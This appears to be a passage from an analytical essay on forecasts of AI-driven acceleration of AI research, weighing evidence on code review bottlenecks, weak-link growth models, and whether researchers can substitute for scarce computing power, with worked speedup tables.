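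Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the condition holds if a one-point improvement on Epoch's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been around 9%, though it seems to be rising. They based the 9% on how much faster engineers are reported to work with AI. If half of that gain were lost before it reached finished research, as more than half of the gain in pull requests is lost at the firms in the Harvard study, the true figure would be about 4.5%, less than a third of the 15% required. The Harvard finding should lower the 9% estimate more than any other number in these forecasts. However, the economists published that estimate in September, before METR's assessment, which suggests that AI's contribution has grown.

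They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress for a while and then runs into a part of the work it can't improve. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one but doesn't improve the other, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Slow checking could end a spurt in the same way. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new model architectures.

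Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also described the paper's numbers as very loose and a first draft.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more optimistic about how far the loop can go. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he and his co-authors have built a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In a simpler model of his, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The faster forecasts therefore depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks, and they would be less plausible if people continued to do the review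 for years.

### Economists' forecasts of weak links

Economists who study growth mostly expect something slower. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the weak-link argument, that the slowest task limits total output, to the whole economy. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that people do.

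Their historical analysis is more useful than these dates for thinking about code review. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. By analogy, a firm should expect a larger gain from an agent that can take over review than from a faster coding agent, which improves a task that machines already do. The 87% is rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

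Their model doesn't treat human checking separately, but checking fits as one of the slow tasks. Chen and Stratton cite the paper among their reasons for expecting that gains on single tasks may not increase a firm's output. Their results are some of the best evidence that weak links exist inside firms, but they don't show when machines will take over those links, which determines the date of any explosion.

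Critics dispute that date. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. He therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

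Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", though they give no numerical forecast. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy and people to spend more and more of their time supervising it. Developers at the Harvard firms moved from coding to review, which fits the second prediction well, but a few years of data can't show whether that change will last for decades.

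### The case for lowering the forecasts, and the replies

The Harvard finding weakens any forecast that treats more code as more progress. Firms with agents wrote 44% more code but resolved only about 14% more issues, and Demirer and colleagues found an even larger gap on GitHub. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, but forecasters should assume a much smaller gain in research, as Kwa and Anthropic both do.

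The weak-link argument also applies to AI companies, though their scarce step may be choosing experiments rather than reviewing code. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The Harvard data come mostly from weaker agents than today's. That may matter less than it seems, since Yining Hua found no reliable increase in merged work after the model upgrades of 2026. If the autumn models need less review, there will be more reason to doubt that the finding applies to newer agents.

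A better reply is that AI companies differ from ordinary firms, because much research code needs little review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR looked specifically for obstacles to further acceleration at Anthropic and observed neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it. Slow code review at a retailer gives someone who accepts METR's estimate little reason to lower it, because METR had direct access to Anthropic and its estimate already includes any delays that review causes there.

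Even the higher estimate in the November revision of the Harvard study is far below the speedups in these forecasts, so the revision is a weaker reply than it may seem.

On balance, the finding should lower estimates of acceleration that rest on counts of code or on employees' reports of their own speed. It should hardly change estimates based on how fast models improve. Forecasts several years ahead depend mainly on how quickly human checking disappears, which the study was not designed to answer.

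### How the speedup changes as people check less

A worked example shows how much the overall speedup depends on the last part of the checking. Kokotajlo expects a 20-fold uplift at the Automated Coder milestone. To isolate the effect of checking, we assume that AI also makes all of the researchers' other work except checking 20 times as fast, which is generous, and that people still check at their old speed.

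If checking was 30% of the original work, researchers become

1 / (0.30 + 0.70/20) = 2.99 times as fast

Greenblatt's rule of thumb then gives an AI R&D speedup of 2.99^0.55, or 1.8 times, with the same number of chips. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of human checking and for smaller and larger speedups of everything else.

| Human checking, as a share of the original work | AI R&D speedup if the rest is 2 times as fast | If the rest is 20 times as fast | If the rest is 100 times as fast |
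|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 |

When AI makes the automated work only twice as fast, human checking makes little difference to the overall speed. That could be why the bottleneck is hard to see in the overall pace of research today. When AI makes that work 20 times as fast, cutting human checking from 10% of the original work to zero adds more overall speed than cutting it from 30% to 10%. If people still do 30% of the original work by hand, making the rest 100 times as fast instead of 20 adds very little.

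The 30% is roughly what the Harvard estimates imply for ordinary software, where developers seem to have spent about a third of their combined coding and review time on review before they had agents. At an AI company, 10% may be more realistic because so much research code is temporary. If agents' work takes 50% longer to check than people's did, the 10% grows to 15%, and the speedup in the middle column falls from 2.9 to about 2.5.

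In the 30% case, researchers whose other work is 20 times as fast would spend about 90% of their time checking. Most companies would try to prevent that long before it happened, by improving automatic tests or accepting more risk. The zero in the bottom row also assumes that AI checks as well as people do. A company that stopped checking would get the same calculated speedup, but some of its research would be wrong.

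### Whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power

The worked example uses the same chips throughout, so its result depends on the extent to which better or faster researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, for example by choosing better experiments or making the training code more efficient. If these methods soon reach their limits, the company would still have to wait for experiments even after automating all the human work.

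The two-input formula from the section on coding speedups also applies here. The table uses Cotra's assumptions that labour and computing power start out equally important and that computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research speedup if researchers are 10 times as productive | If they are 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

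If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is 0.5, even tireless, error-free researchers could at most double the pace of research. With an elasticity of 2, a company that automated its research could speed it up 30-fold without adding computing power.

The published evidence does not settle which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that if salaries rise faster than chip prices and companies respond by buying many more chips per researcher, the two can probably replace each other fairly easily. In one version of the model they fitted to the data, companies can substitute labour for computing power, but in another, which takes into account that useful experiments must grow along with the leading models,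 they largely can't. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Estimates for other parts of the economy are lower. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in American industry, and Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for code and the human effort that follows it. Neither estimate measures how well skilled researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies a value of 1, but that value is an assumption.

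METR's assessment offers an indirect test of σ. By Cotra's reasoning, a doubling of overall progress means that algorithms improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If σ were 0.5 and the inputs equally important, no amount of extra labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast. So if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic by adding to researchers' labour, σ is probably higher than 0.5. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, algorithms would have to improve only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible with a σ of 0.5. METR's estimate is therefore too uncertain to settle the dispute.

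### From partial to full automation

People limit how much AI can speed up work while they still do part of it, but that limit disappears once AI does all of it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so anyone who believes full automation is possible will find it hard to describe a future without explosive growth. A forecaster could therefore see finished output rise slowly for years, conclude that AI has little effect, and be badly wrong soon afterwards.

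The same paper describes slow automation as one of the more compelling reasons an explosion might not happen. If AI begins to speed up research long before it can do all of it, the gains are spread over many years. In the worked example with everything else 20 times as fast, the AI R&D speedup is 2.9 when people still check 10% of the original work, 3.6 at 5%, 4.7 at 1% and 5.2 at zero. If that share fell from 10% by one percentage point a year, the speedup would take ten years to rise from 2.9 to 5.2.

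Full automation doesn't guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Anthropic expects that AI may one day design its own successors, but says this would also require enough computing power.

The change could be abrupt because a company partly decides how much human checking to do. AI reviewers may improve gradually for two years while a company keeps its rule that a person must approve every change to the training code. When it drops the rule, the share of human checking falls from 10% to almost nothing in a day. In the example, research would soon run nearly twice as fast, although the AI is no better than it was the day before. A company gains more from dropping human review when that review is slower relative to everything else, so it is also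 more tempted to drop it before anyone knows whether the AI reviewers are good enough.
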